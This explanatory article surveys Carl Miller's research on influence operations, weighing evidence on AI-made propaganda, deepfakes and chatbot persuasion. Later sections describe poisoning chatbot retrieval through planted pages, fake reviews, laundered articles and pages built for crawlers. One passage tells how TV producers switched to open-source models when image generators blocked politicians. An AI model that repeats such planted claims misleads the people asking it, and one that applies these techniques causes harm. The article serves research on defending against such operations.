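# Carl Miller on generative AI, disinformation and manipulation at scale

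## Carl Miller and his account of information warfare

Carl Miller is a British researcher and writer on online influence campaigns. His work covers who runs them, how they work and what governments might do about them. Since 2022 he has focused more on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Propagandists can use it to make their material and to persuade people. They can also plant material on the web in the hope that chatbots will find it and pass it on, which is the subject of Miller's most recent work. His arguments about both tactics rest on a view he had largely formed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in which lying plays a smaller part in manipulation than most people suppose.

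Miller took a master's degree in war studies at King's College London, and his first jobs dealt with counterterrorism and radicalisation. He co-founded the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media at Demos, a London think tank. ISD's *Carl Miller*, a profile by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, dates the centre to 2011. The company CASM Technology followed in 2014. Both develop methods for studying more posts than any survey or team of readers could handle. CREST's *Carl Miller*, a profile by a British centre for security research, lists among the results an analysis of more than 100,000 messages from Chinese diplomatic accounts.

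Miller's book *The Death of the Gods* (2018) is mostly reporting. He met someone in Kosovo who made a living from fake news, spent time with the British Army's 77th Brigade, which works on information and psychological warfare, and watched hackers compete in Las Vegas. He summarises the book's thesis on the *AI* page of his website, saying that digital forms of power have worn away older ones, such as newspapers, experts and established companies. He has continued to report on influence operations since then. *Information Warfare*, his list of that work, ranges from disputed Wikipedia edits to a study with the BBC World Service, launched in October 2026, of more than 100,000 posts from known disinformation accounts in Russian and Arabic.

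Miller has spent over a decade analysing information warfare campaigns and knows how people put them together, but he relies on others for the inner workings of AI. In the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Can We Code Power Responsibly?* (2023), he said he was "by no means an engineer of these models".

### Four terms and a campaign of true stories

The field has no settled vocabulary, and Miller is open about it. In *Information Warfare*, an interview that the law firm Mishcon de Reya posted in May 2022, he described himself as "groping for the words" and tried three terms in one sentence.

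An *influence operation* is an organised and usually covert effort to change what a target audience thinks, feels or does. *Information warfare* is the wider idea, behind many such operations, that information is a theatre of war, like land, sea, air and space, in which states and others fight for advantage. *FIMI*, or foreign information manipulation and interference, is the official European term for hostile influence operations from abroad. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm, coined the term. *Disinformation* has the least settled meaning of the four. Wanless (2023) observed in *There Is No Getting Ahead of Disinformation Without Moving Past It* that five people asked to define it will probably give five answers. Some definitions require falsehood and others require only that the material mislead, though most require that people spread it on purpose. Miller generally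 uses the word narrowly, for deliberate untruth.

Suppose a government secretly runs several hundred accounts that pose as residents of a foreign city and share nothing but accurate newspaper reports of violent crime by immigrants. Every report would pass a fact-check, so none is disinformation in Miller's narrow sense, but someone who follows the accounts will still end up with a badly wrong idea of how dangerous the city is. The scheme is an influence operation because somebody planned it, coordinated it and hid their involvement. It counts as FIMI because a foreign government was responsible, and information warfare is the doctrine under which that government would have considered the scheme worth the money. Miller told Mishcon de Reya that he often sees this pattern in real campaigns, where accounts amplify stories from the Daily Mail, shut out other stories, and so build "a very warped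 picture of the world".

*Disinformation as Ground Shifting in Great Power Competition*, published by the US Army War College, gives an example involving states. After 141 members of the United Nations condemned Russia's attack on Ukraine, Russian operations stressed that countries like China, with more people than the European Union, had refused to impose sanctions. The claim is largely accurate, but it lumps together governments with quite different motives in order to suggest that most of the world is on Russia's side. The paper proposes widening the definition of disinformation to include such cases, whereas Miller would rather stop using the word as the name of the problem.

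### From changing beliefs to confirming them

Miller's view of how information operations affect people has changed over the years. In *Fake News and Future Warfare*, an essay for a 2018 report published by the law firm Carter-Ruck, he defined fake news as the intentional creation and amplification of information, drawing on psychology, to change attitudes and beliefs. This definition already made no mention of falsehood. The essay traced the techniques to 4chan, an anonymous message board whose users rigged TIME magazine's online poll of influential people, ran fake accounts to make hashtags trend and knocked corporate websites off the first page of search results. The armed forces then took an interest. Miller, who used the heading "Your opinion is a military target", quoted a 2009 NATO doctrine on weakening an enemy's will, and British and Russian documents from 2014 that count information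 among the means of war.

By May 2022 Miller's emphasis had changed, and he told Mishcon de Reya that operations are "really not lying to people". They work on a person's identity, on the friends and values that go with it, and on feelings such as rage, a sense of wrong and sometimes humour. They confirm what the audience already believes and then guide it in a certain direction. The guiding matters as much as the confirming, because the operator wants a next step, such as a vote, a share or a readiness to distrust a whole class of sources. Miller (2024), in *Directing Responses Against Illicit Influence Operations (D-RAIL)*, gave as examples campaigns that extol Putin's strength through memes of bears, cultivate a certain sense of patriotism or masculinity, or pick out errors in scientific journals and make sure the audience sees little else. A witness before Canada's parliament made a related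 point in testimony on openparliament.ca, saying that operations drawing on sexism and xenophobia contain little that a correction could address, because one cannot "fact-check racism away".

It is hard to establish how far the claim holds. *From Panic to Policy* (2024), a review of the evidence on foreign propaganda, describes the relationship between people's attitudes and their media consumption as "murky, at best". Miller's version is harder still to test, because surveys before and after an operation that mostly confirms existing beliefs will show little change, just as they would if the operation had achieved nothing. Evidence for it has to come from what operators put out, which Miller can observe, and from what audiences go on to do, which is much harder to see from outside.

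### The hashtags of March 2022

Miller had just published a study of the observable part of information warfare. His article for The Atlantic, *Stop Saying Ukraine Is Winning the Information War* (2022), disputed the Western consensus that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had beaten Russia at propaganda.

On 2 March 2022, the day of a United Nations vote condemning the invasion, the hashtags #IStandWithPutin and #IStandWithRussia trended on Twitter. By 9 March just under 10,000 accounts had shared one of them at least five times. Miller and his colleagues used language models to analyse the last 200 tweets from each account and map the accounts, placing those with similar wording close together. The team then read a random selection of accounts from across the map.

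The accounts clustered by claimed nationality and language. A dense Indian group mostly retweeted support for Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his party. Another group wrote in Urdu, Sindhi and Farsi, and a third, ostensibly South African, included Nigerians, Ghanaians and Kenyans. The last cluster had no common language or place and few followers, and many of its accounts were created on the day of the invasion or on 2 March. Retweets made up 70 to 80 percent of the activity in every cluster except the South African one. The memes contrasted Western hypocrisy and NATO expansion with Russia's friendship with India and its supposed part in African liberation.

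Almost none of this addressed Western users, and Miller based his argument on that. People in the West judge the information war by their own feeds, but Russia may be campaigning elsewhere. Zelensky had framed the war as Russia against the West, which won him admirers in Europe and North America but helped him little where people resent the West. Miller wrote that campaigns work far better with "a powerful truth at their core", and in many countries the antipathy to the West and the sympathy for Russia are real.

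The study is better evidence of the campaign's aim and content than of its success. Miller acknowledged that he had looked only at Twitter, could not tie the activity to the Russian state, and did not know the proportions of real people and suspected paid networks. The data don't measure whether the campaign changed anyone's mind in Delhi or Johannesburg. A year into the war, *Globally, Russia May Actually Not Be Losing the Information War*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reached a judgement similar to Miller's about much of the world outside the United States and the EU. But opinion there may owe more to history than to social media. The journalist Tushar Dhara told Miller that Indian warmth towards Moscow goes back decades.

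### Why the name of the problem matters

If operations can use true statements, "disinformation" is a poor name for the threat. Miller wrote that calling these campaigns disinformation is like confusing "a bayonet charge for all of warfare". He also thinks the name does damage, as he says in the title of an article for World Politics Review, *Focusing on "disinformation" causes more problems than it solves*. In an August 2024 essay for the research group EU DisinfoLab, he argues that most false statements online don't endanger democracy (his example is people who lie about their height on Tinder), and that much of what does endanger it isn't false. The name also affects which remedies people choose. Those who think they face disinformation turn to fact-checkers, digital literacy lessons and pressure on platforms to remove lies, while those who think they face an operation look for its staff,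 money and servers, which is where Miller's own strategy, D-RAIL, begins.

Dropping falsehood from the definition makes it harder to distinguish an illicit operation from an advertising campaign or an embassy's press office. Secrecy would distinguish them, but Miller describes the campaigns as only "sometimes covert". Being orchestrated and professional doesn't set them apart either, since advertisers are both. The remaining criterion is hostile intent, which outsiders usually have to infer.

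A 2022 Carnegie Endowment essay also warns that the problems experts focus on tend to resemble the solutions or measurements available to them. This applies to the fact-checker who sees widespread false claims, and to Miller, whose tools detect groups of accounts acting in step and who concludes that coordination is the central problem. He may be right, but if he were wrong, he would be slow to discover it using these methods.

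### Power and the bars of its cage

Miller's work on operations draws on a more general idea about power. In the Carnegie Council interview of 6 September 2023, he defined power as the ability to shape the world and therefore people's lives, whether by force, money or persuasion. He pictures society's controls on power as the bars of a cage. Laws are the most obvious bars, and norms, professional codes and ethical frameworks are others. When technology changes who holds power or what form it takes, power escapes between the bars because they were set for its older form.

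Information warfare is one of Miller's examples. Conventional war has rules, but he sees no equivalent rules of engagement for the information space. AI is another example, and he expected it to remake far more than social media had. He argued that the struggle was "never going to be about the technology itself" but about recasting laws and norms. He thinks states are strong enough to do this because they have courts, taxes and armies, which companies lack.

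### How a chatbot comes by its answers

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In training, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text. Further training makes it better at following instructions and answering questions. The model answers a user's question one fragment at a time, with each fragment depending on the question and the answer so far. In 2023 Miller called these models "sophisticated auto-completes", with no understanding behind the words. The phrase still describes how they produce text, but it is now a poor estimate of what they can do, and Miller said at the time that they were developing quickly.

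A model that answers from training alone looks nothing up and relies on its internal numbers, which were shaped by text from before the training ended. Anyone who wants to change such answers by planting text has to get it into the training data in advance, and it may not have any effect among everything else there.

Most current assistants can also search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system turns the question into a search, fetches some documents and gives the model their text along with the question. The model writes its answer from all of this, often with links. Without retrieval, a model has no information about a charity that opened last month, for example, and will either answer that it has none or make something up. With retrieval, it will describe the charity from whatever pages the search returns, and if the charity's own site is the only one, the answer will mostly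 be the charity's account of itself. Miller (2026) concludes in *AI Manipulation* that whoever controls what these systems retrieve "gains influence over what they say", without changing the model.

That essay, dated 7 September 2026, centres on the distinction between AI as a tool of manipulation and AI as its target. When AI is the tool, an operator uses a model to write posts, fake videos or argue with voters. When AI is the target, the operator publishes pages for models to retrieve, and the models repeat the claims to people who ask questions in good faith. *GEO for Geopolitics*, by Miller, Perry and Devine for Demos, describes a test in which five models did this with material from a sanctioned Russian operation.

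The idea of AI as a target is slightly at odds with what Miller said in 2022. An operator can flatter the identity of someone scrolling through memes, but someone who asks a chatbot about an organisation they have never heard of has no belief about it to confirm. They receive a plain factual claim, which may be true or false. Disinformation in the old, narrow sense may therefore matter more here than his earlier account allowed.

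## AI as a tool for producing propaganda and persuading people

Miller has studied AI as a target of propaganda in some detail, but his remarks about AI as a tool for making it are short and scattered over several years. One of the clearest comes late in the 2023 Carnegie Council interview, when the host asked about red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Miller wanted a "societal" version because he thought researchers and policymakers had little idea yet how generative AI would be misused. They kept naming the same use, deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) for disinformation. He said that if he were a bad actor, he could think of "much juicier and I think more powerful uses" than making fake videos and spamming people with them, but he didn't say what they were.

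On *Speaking*, a page of his website that dates from 2025 or later, Carl Miller offers talks on how criminals win trust and on a new wave of scams "bolstered by AI-generated manipulation". He also mentions there that people are divorcing over love affairs with chatbots. In June 2025 he published an article in the online magazine UnHerd, *Will chatbots become cult leaders?* Fraud and trust came up again in March 2026, when Nahai (2026) interviewed him for the podcast episode *LLMs*. In his September 2026 essay on AI manipulation, Miller wrote that language models increasingly affect how people are "advised, taught and comforted".

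Miller had already offered a reason for such attachments in 2023, when he said the models "feel so human" that users struggle not to sense a mind in them. That autumn he presented *Power Trip*, Intelligence Squared's five-part podcast series on AI and power. The parts cover technology, work, society, governance and the future of humanity. None is mainly about disinformation, but in the last he looked at how people's sense of what feels human enough is changing.

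Together, Miller's remarks suggest that he worries more about a machine that someone trusts or loves than about a flood of fake posts. This interpretation is based on scattered comments, though, and the speaking page is meant to sell talks.

### Four steps from cheap text to changed minds

The standard argument that generative AI makes propaganda more dangerous is older than any of these remarks. Goldstein and colleagues set out its core in January 2023, when they argued that language models would cut the cost of running influence operations. The full argument needs four premises:

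1. AI cuts the cost of making content.
2. AI improves the content, or fits it to the person who sees it.
3. The content reaches people.
4. It changes what they think or do.

Producing more propaganda with AI may not increase its influence. Suppose an operator pays writers for ten articles a week, each with 1,000 readers, then switches to AI and publishes 100 a week. If the total readership stays the same, each article now has 100 readers, and the operator has saved money per article without gaining influence.

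Miller accepts the premise about cost, since he talks of "cranking out" fake videos. His comments on scams and love affairs imply that AI can also make manipulation better or more personal, and that some people act on it. He doesn't say in these comments whether AI-made political propaganda reaches many people or changes their minds.

### Twenty-five voters in Southend

A television experiment seemed to confirm all four premises. Channel 4 broadcast *Can AI Steal Your Vote?* on 27 June 2024, a week before the British general election. Miller lists the programme among his media work, but his role is unclear. The trade magazine Broadcast names Nick Parnes and Martin Turner as executive producers and Cathy Newman as presenter, and does not mention him. TV Guide's *Can AI Steal Your Vote?* refers only to "political experts" who advised on the material, so none of these sources shows that Miller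 designed the programme.

For two weeks, the production company, Kalel Productions, worked with 25 undecided voters from 12 households in Southend-on-Sea, pushing six households towards Labour and six towards the Conservatives. According to the New Statesman (2024), the voters thought they were giving their reactions to "news and campaign material". *Does AI really pose a risk to democracy?*, a viewer's account on Lib Dem Voice, adds that they believed the parties had not yet released this material.

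The producers gave the voters a purpose-built social media app called Echo, where ChatGPT had written most of the messages. Households on the Labour side saw a fake Rishi Sunak announce a £35 charge for GP appointments. Those on the Conservative side saw a fake Keir Starmer promise to put asylum seekers with children at the top of the housing list. Both groups also heard "hot mic" recordings, in which the politician seemed unaware the microphone was on. In a mock election between the two parties, 23 of the 25 voted the way the material had pushed them.

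The New Statesman took this to mean that AI's success rate with floating voters could be as high as 92 percent, which overstates the effect. With only two parties on the ballot, about half of the undecided voters, 12 or 13 people, would have voted the way they were pushed anyway, so the material probably moved ten or eleven. That is still a lot, and luck is a poor explanation. If 25 people voted by tossing coins, 23 or more would match the push about once in 100,000 tries. People who live together influence each other, which weakens that calculation, but even 12 households voting as blocks would rarely match the push so closely.

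The experiment's main weakness is that it can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the messages. The two halves of the group act as a rough control for each other, since they saw opposite material and voted in opposite directions. But the published accounts mention no third group that saw the same stories from human writers and actors, or that followed the ordinary campaign. Two weeks of damaging claims about one party, passed off as genuine, might have swayed these voters even if people had produced them without AI.

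The voters had also agreed to look at the material. In a real campaign, many people would have scrolled past it, and the parties would have denied the false policies within hours. One participant looked up a claim about Labour's Angela Rayner and found nothing to support it.

The programme is much better evidence on how hard this kind of material is to make. Turner told Broadcast that he had never made any before and used publicly available tools for most of it. When the leading image generators began to block pictures of politicians, he switched to open-source models. The switch took him half a day, and the results were slightly worse but "good enough". But the producers made the hot mic recordings with a specialist AI studio.

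### What operators have produced

People running real influence campaigns have had the same tools for several years, and for some time their results were poor. Graphika, a company that investigates such campaigns online, concluded in *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025) that AI had helped them produce content at scale, but that the content was of low quality.

Some of the cases from 2026 look better made. In October OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation with a supposed research platform and an Iranian one with invented journalists. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to create seven reporters and write their copy, and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies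 influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy felt authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI judged that AI gave the operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*.

Propaganda operators also use AI to reduce their office work. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce articles.

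The safeguards in commercial products don't make propaganda much harder to produce. Ahmed's team at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and ran further tests in October. The chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but some would still make fake election images, and most failed to recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own.

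All this supports the premises about cost and, by now, about quality. But the known cases are probably not typical, because AI companies can detect misuse of their own services but not of open models run on private computers. Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, an essay for King's College London, expects professional operators to prefer such models for that reason.

### The audience is the bottleneck

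In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that commentators had overstated the effect of generative AI. They argue that target audiences are hard to reach, that mass persuasion is hard even when a campaign does reach them, and that people's social circumstances, culture and personal history influence their votes more than AI-generated content does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined individual cases and came to a similar conclusion, that political misinformation is not an AI problem.

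The models have improved a great deal since 2024, but that only partly weakens the argument, because although better models write better articles, people have no more time to read them.

Operators who lack an audience have ways to reach one. The Iranian plan was to place stories in real newspapers, where those papers' readers would see them, though the outlets were small and few people may have read the stories. Operators can also reach people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026 a video, probably AI-made, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's claims to users. This is a case of AI being used as a target.

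### Fake videos and long conversations

Deepfake videos seem less persuasive than their reputation suggests. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments conducted in autumn 2020 with 5,724 Americans. Deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politician shown about as much as other kinds of fake news and traditional attack adverts did.

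Those were early deepfakes. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes a later experiment with deepfakes of Irish politicians, which found that better fakes leave more false memories. Of the participants who read about an invented event, 6 percent later "remembered" it, compared with 14 percent of those who got an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent when the researchers had paid a service to make the deepfake.

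The effect on political attitudes was modest, and one of the two stories had none. For the other, about Simon Harris, the paid-for video cut people's desire to vote for him by 23 percent, and an audio-only version cut it by 31 percent. Channel 4's producers had similarly noticed that their voters doubted the hot mic recordings more than the videos but were more affected by them, because the voters thought they were overhearing something private.

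Conversation has given stronger results. In a study that Lin and colleagues published in Nature in 2025, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. A shift of that size would change the votes only of people near the middle of the scale. Someone who put their preference for Trump at 80 would move to about 76 and still vote for him. Olejnik notes that the effects were larger than those video advertising usually has in surveys, and that experiments in Canada and Poland also found significant shifts.

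The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* cites evidence that the changes can persist for weeks, though much of the research comes from controlled settings. The same method can also do good. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses work in which chatbots durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by going through the evidence with them.

These experiments share a weakness with Channel 4's, which is that the researchers supplied the audience. Getting voters to spend ten minutes with a propagandist's chatbot may be harder than persuading them once they are talking to it. In October 2026, DiResta accepted that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but treated their influence on public opinion as an open question, which seems about right.

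### Personal messages or more facts

In the largest study of AI persuasion so far, published in Science in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 80,000 people. According to The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025), models such as GPT-4o became far more persuasive when the researchers told them to focus on facts and information, and made around 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. This differs from popular accounts, which often describe AI that plays on each voter's fears.

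Tailoring the message to the individual made it only slightly more persuasive. Olejnik reports that information density explained 44 percent of the persuasive impact, and that extra training for persuasion and prompts that asked for information had the strongest effects.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), which summarises the Science paper, reports that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. The Nature study found no substantial gain from trying to mislead, so the falsehoods themselves probably weren't what persuaded people. More likely, a model pushed to produce more claims runs out of accurate ones and makes more errors. An operator with enough true facts might do just as well, which agrees with Miller's point that campaigns can work without lies.

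The finding that personalisation seems to matter little applies mainly to messages fitted to what a campaign already knows about someone, such as their age or party. A chatbot also responds to what the person has just told it. Olejnik imagines a voter who mentions caring more about schools than transit, and a system that then reframes its case for a housing policy around schools. Every chatbot in these studies could do this to some extent, including those without personal data, so the results don't show that a leaflet with the same 25 claims would work as well as the conversation.

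If persuasion depends largely on the quantity of claims, the premise about cost becomes more important. An operator would need only a model that can keep producing plausible claims, not a stolen database of personal profiles, and such models have become cheap.

### Confirming beliefs or changing them

Some of these results fit well with Miller's view that manipulation mostly confirms what people already believe. After the Channel 4 producers revealed the deception, some voters told them they knew the material was fake, "but the anger is real", and that it would still affect their vote. Parnes recalled others who accepted that a politician had never said the words but answered, "Still, I knew it." The American deepfake experiments are also consistent with his view, since people tended to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party.

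Recent research on Russian operations also partly supports him. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a study by Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues at Clemson, who followed invented stories about Zelensky from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 as they moved from social media into Google searches. On this account, Russia now tries to change what people talk about and rarely tries to change what they believe. An operation could then succeed without changing anyone's preferences, and the persuasion experiments would not detect it.

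The chatbot studies are harder to reconcile with Miller's view. Some participants became firmer in their existing opinions, but others moved towards a candidate they opposed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models "politely providing relevant facts and evidence", which is very different from the rage and group loyalty that Miller described in 2022.

Both accounts can be true because they concern different situations. Miller was describing what operators do on social media, where a post gets a second or two of attention and an appeal to identity works faster than an argument. The experiments measured the effect of ten minutes of argument. If operators learn to hold such conversations with large numbers of people, Miller's description of manipulation will need revising.

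His remarks about love affairs and cult leaders suggest another route, in which a chatbot becomes someone's companion before it starts to influence their opinions. A ten-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test that. Olejnik expects something similar, with campaigns built around an artificial persona that stays in contact with people across platforms and from one election to the next. This is a forecast, and he doesn't claim to have found such a campaign.

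## AI models as the target of propaganda

An operator who makes propaganda with AI still has to find people to show it to. Targeting AI models partly avoids this problem, because people already come to chatbots with questions. Miller argues that people increasingly ask chatbots for information and that chatbots search the live web before they answer, so whoever shapes the pages the chatbots find also shapes the answer.

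There is little doubt about the first two steps. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* reports that 42 percent of American adults use chatbots to search for information and that most AI queries end without a click on any source. The third step needs more evidence, because most pages that could appear in an answer are left out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining GEO* that ChatGPT cited only 3.1 percent of 3,554 retrieved pages, or about 110.

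### Optimisation, poisoning and laundering

*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) is the commercial practice of shaping content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise it. It grew out of efforts to get websites to the top of search results. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the business and gives a forecast that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034. Most of this is ordinary marketing, but Miller worries that states could easily adopt the techniques. He doesn't accuse the companies of working for states.

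*RAG poisoning* means publishing or altering web material so that models retrieve it and repeat its claims. A poisoned page can show up in answers within hours, and it stops affecting them once the search engine drops it. Tampering with training data is a slower attack, but any effect lasts as long as people use the model. Writers often call both attacks "LLM grooming", which makes their findings hard to compare.

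The clearest demonstration of RAG poisoning comes from commerce. The Cipher Brief describes an investigation by Chinese state television in which researchers flooded the web with fake reviews of a fitness tracker that did not exist. Chatbots were recommending it within hours. An invented product could not have been in the models' training data, so the recommendations must have come from the fake reviews.

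*Synthetic laundering* is the Demos report's term for making one source look like many through a network of linked sites. A model that retrieves five pages with the same story may write that several outlets have reported it, even if four of them copied the fifth. Reposting an article on a single unrelated site can also hide where it came from. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that ChatGPT had cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT in answers to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. The link went to an Azerbaijani website that had reposted the article.

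### The Demos test

In *GEO for Geopolitics* (Demos, July 2026), Miller and colleagues looked for the same effect with a real influence operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights organisation. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the EU have sanctioned it.

Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, for Euronews, is the fullest press account. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles, wrote prompts based on them in English, French and German, and gave the prompts to five models. Miller called the claims "lurid"; one is that Ukraine turns the bodies of its dead soldiers into meat products.

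The test produced 3,000 responses, which would be four for each combination of narrative, language and model if the researchers divided them evenly:

- 498 responses (16.6 percent) served the operation's aims, by endorsing its claims, repeating them uncritically or treating them as a legitimate part of a debate.
- 927 responses (30.9 percent) engaged with the subject but did not flag the source as sanctioned or illegitimate.
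- About 1,560 responses (52 percent) rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini about allegations that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian frontline warehouses and shops, it cited one of the Foundation's articles as evidence for them.

The published descriptions of the second group don't clearly separate answers that relied on the Foundation's article, which are serious failures, from answers that discussed Ukraine's power shortages using other sources, which do the user very little harm. Adding the first two groups together therefore doesn't show that nearly half the answers spread propaganda. The figure of 498 is firmer, but all 3,000 responses trace back to ten articles, and another ten might have given quite a different rate.

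### Small models and company replies

On his website Miller calls the systems "five frontier AI models", which normally means the most capable models available. Nilsson-Julien names four of them: GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.20. The fifth was a version of Anthropic's Claude that she doesn't specify. The first three are small, cheap models from 2025, so "frontier" is the wrong word for them, though it fits Grok 4.20 better. Cheap models still matter because developers build many products on them, but the results are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would have done.

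OpenAI made a similar objection, telling Euronews that it had since retired the model and had offered it only to developers, never in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the "raw" model in the study from Vibe Work, its ready-made agent, which has built-in reasoning and scans the context of a request. These points are fair, but neither reply, as Euronews reported it, included evidence that the consumer product does better on the same questions. Google and xAI had not responded when the article appeared.

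A source familiar with Anthropic said that the company has a team to detect and disrupt foreign influence operations, and that Claude presents a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. Presenting a range of perspectives is sensible in a real dispute but could make things worse with an invented story, such as the one about human meat, since the 498 answers Demos counted included those that treated such claims as part of a legitimate debate.

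### Whether the models found the claims or remembered them

The Demos test shows that models repeated the operation's material. For Miller's account to hold, the models must also have retrieved that material live, the operation must have deliberately built its sites for machines, and this design must have caused the models to repeat the material. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the report, accepts that the models repeated the material but attributes this to leading questions and disputes the other three claims.

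The wording of a question affects the answer. Maristany de las Casas asked four chatbots neutral, biased and malicious questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11 percent of answers to neutral questions, 18 percent to biased ones and 24 percent to malicious ones. The Demos prompts started from the propaganda itself, so the 16.6 percent figure is closer to the rate for someone who has already heard one of these stories and asks about it than to the rate for someone who asks ordinary questions about Ukraine.

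flyingpenguin also objects that the researchers never checked whether the models had simply remembered the claims from training. The obvious check is to ask the same questions with web search turned off. The Institute of the Estonian Language has tested models this way on other Russian narratives, with 75 questions and 60 models. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Anthropic's models did best and Mistral's came in the bottom third. (A Claude model graded the answers, which might favour its relatives, though disinformation experts validated the grading.) Models therefore differ a good deal in how well they resist propaganda before they have searched for anything.

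Miller's evidence for retrieval is that the responses cited the operation's content through 437 different links across a network of sites. A model can make up a web address or reproduce one from its training data, but it is unlikely to do so hundreds of times for obscure pages, so the models very probably retrieved many of them. The links don't show that retrieval caused each of the 498 bad answers.

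Two other studies suggest caution on this point. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested whether chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. Their percentages imply that 14 of the 21 answers supporting a false claim came from Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site. The claims may have come from other sources, or Gemini may just have repeated what the question assumed.

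The second study, Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), includes a small experiment in which researchers blocked 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. The block reduced the number of answers for which those sites turned up from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Perhaps the answers didn't depend on those sites, or perhaps Claude found the same claims on sites that weren't on the list, as would happen if the propaganda had been successfully laundered.

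### Pages built for machines

The Demos researchers also audited the operation's web pages. Miller reports that 98 percent of these pages gave AI crawlers, the programs that collect web text, unlimited permission to extract it. The articles were full of statistics, rarely hedged their claims and cited invented chains of sources. He says models wrongly treat these features as signs of authority.

flyingpenguin replies that the page setting which the report treats as a strong sign of deliberate targeting, a line of code that lets search engines show extracts of any length, is one that a standard WordPress plugin adds by itself. This objection holds up. The same line is in the code of the page for Underhill's *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (2026), an ordinary trade news article. It is also in the page for Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026),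 by an organisation that works against disinformation. The setting would say something about intent only if it were much rarer on comparable honest sites.

The style of the articles is also weak evidence. Propagandists were writing confidently and inventing sources long before chatbots, and Prigozhin set up the Foundation the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its staff could have adapted the site later, and comparing its pages with older versions might show whether they did.

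Other operations provide better evidence of intent. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian firm. Under the name Project 2026, the firm planned news sites, fake research institutes and online encyclopaedias modelled on Wikipedia, which it hoped would influence chatbots as well as human readers. United24 Media adds that the plan for Germany listed about 200,000 existing web pages and a target of "training" six AI platforms a month. Because a contractor has reasons to exaggerate in such documents, they are better evidence of the firm's aims than of its results.

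Russia isn't the only state involved. 404 Media reported on an Israeli-funded synthetic think tank aimed at AI search results. The think tank's filings under American foreign-agent rules include an invoice for $900,000.

### Data voids

Even if the Foundation did build its pages for machines, they may have come up simply because of *data voids*. These are topics on which reliable sources say little, so a search mostly finds unreliable ones. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain most of what people have called LLM grooming.

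In April 2025, researchers in Manchester and Bern repeatedly put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported a false claim. Another measure was links to Pravda sites, which appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), mostly to debunk the claim or call it unverified. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to the ten narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, contained no Pravda links.

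The study was small, and the models it tested are now old. Alyukov and colleagues' *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025) explains that the chatbots determined automatically whether to search the web. Some answers may therefore have involved no retrieval. The pattern is still consistent with chatbots falling back on bad sources when they have no good ones.

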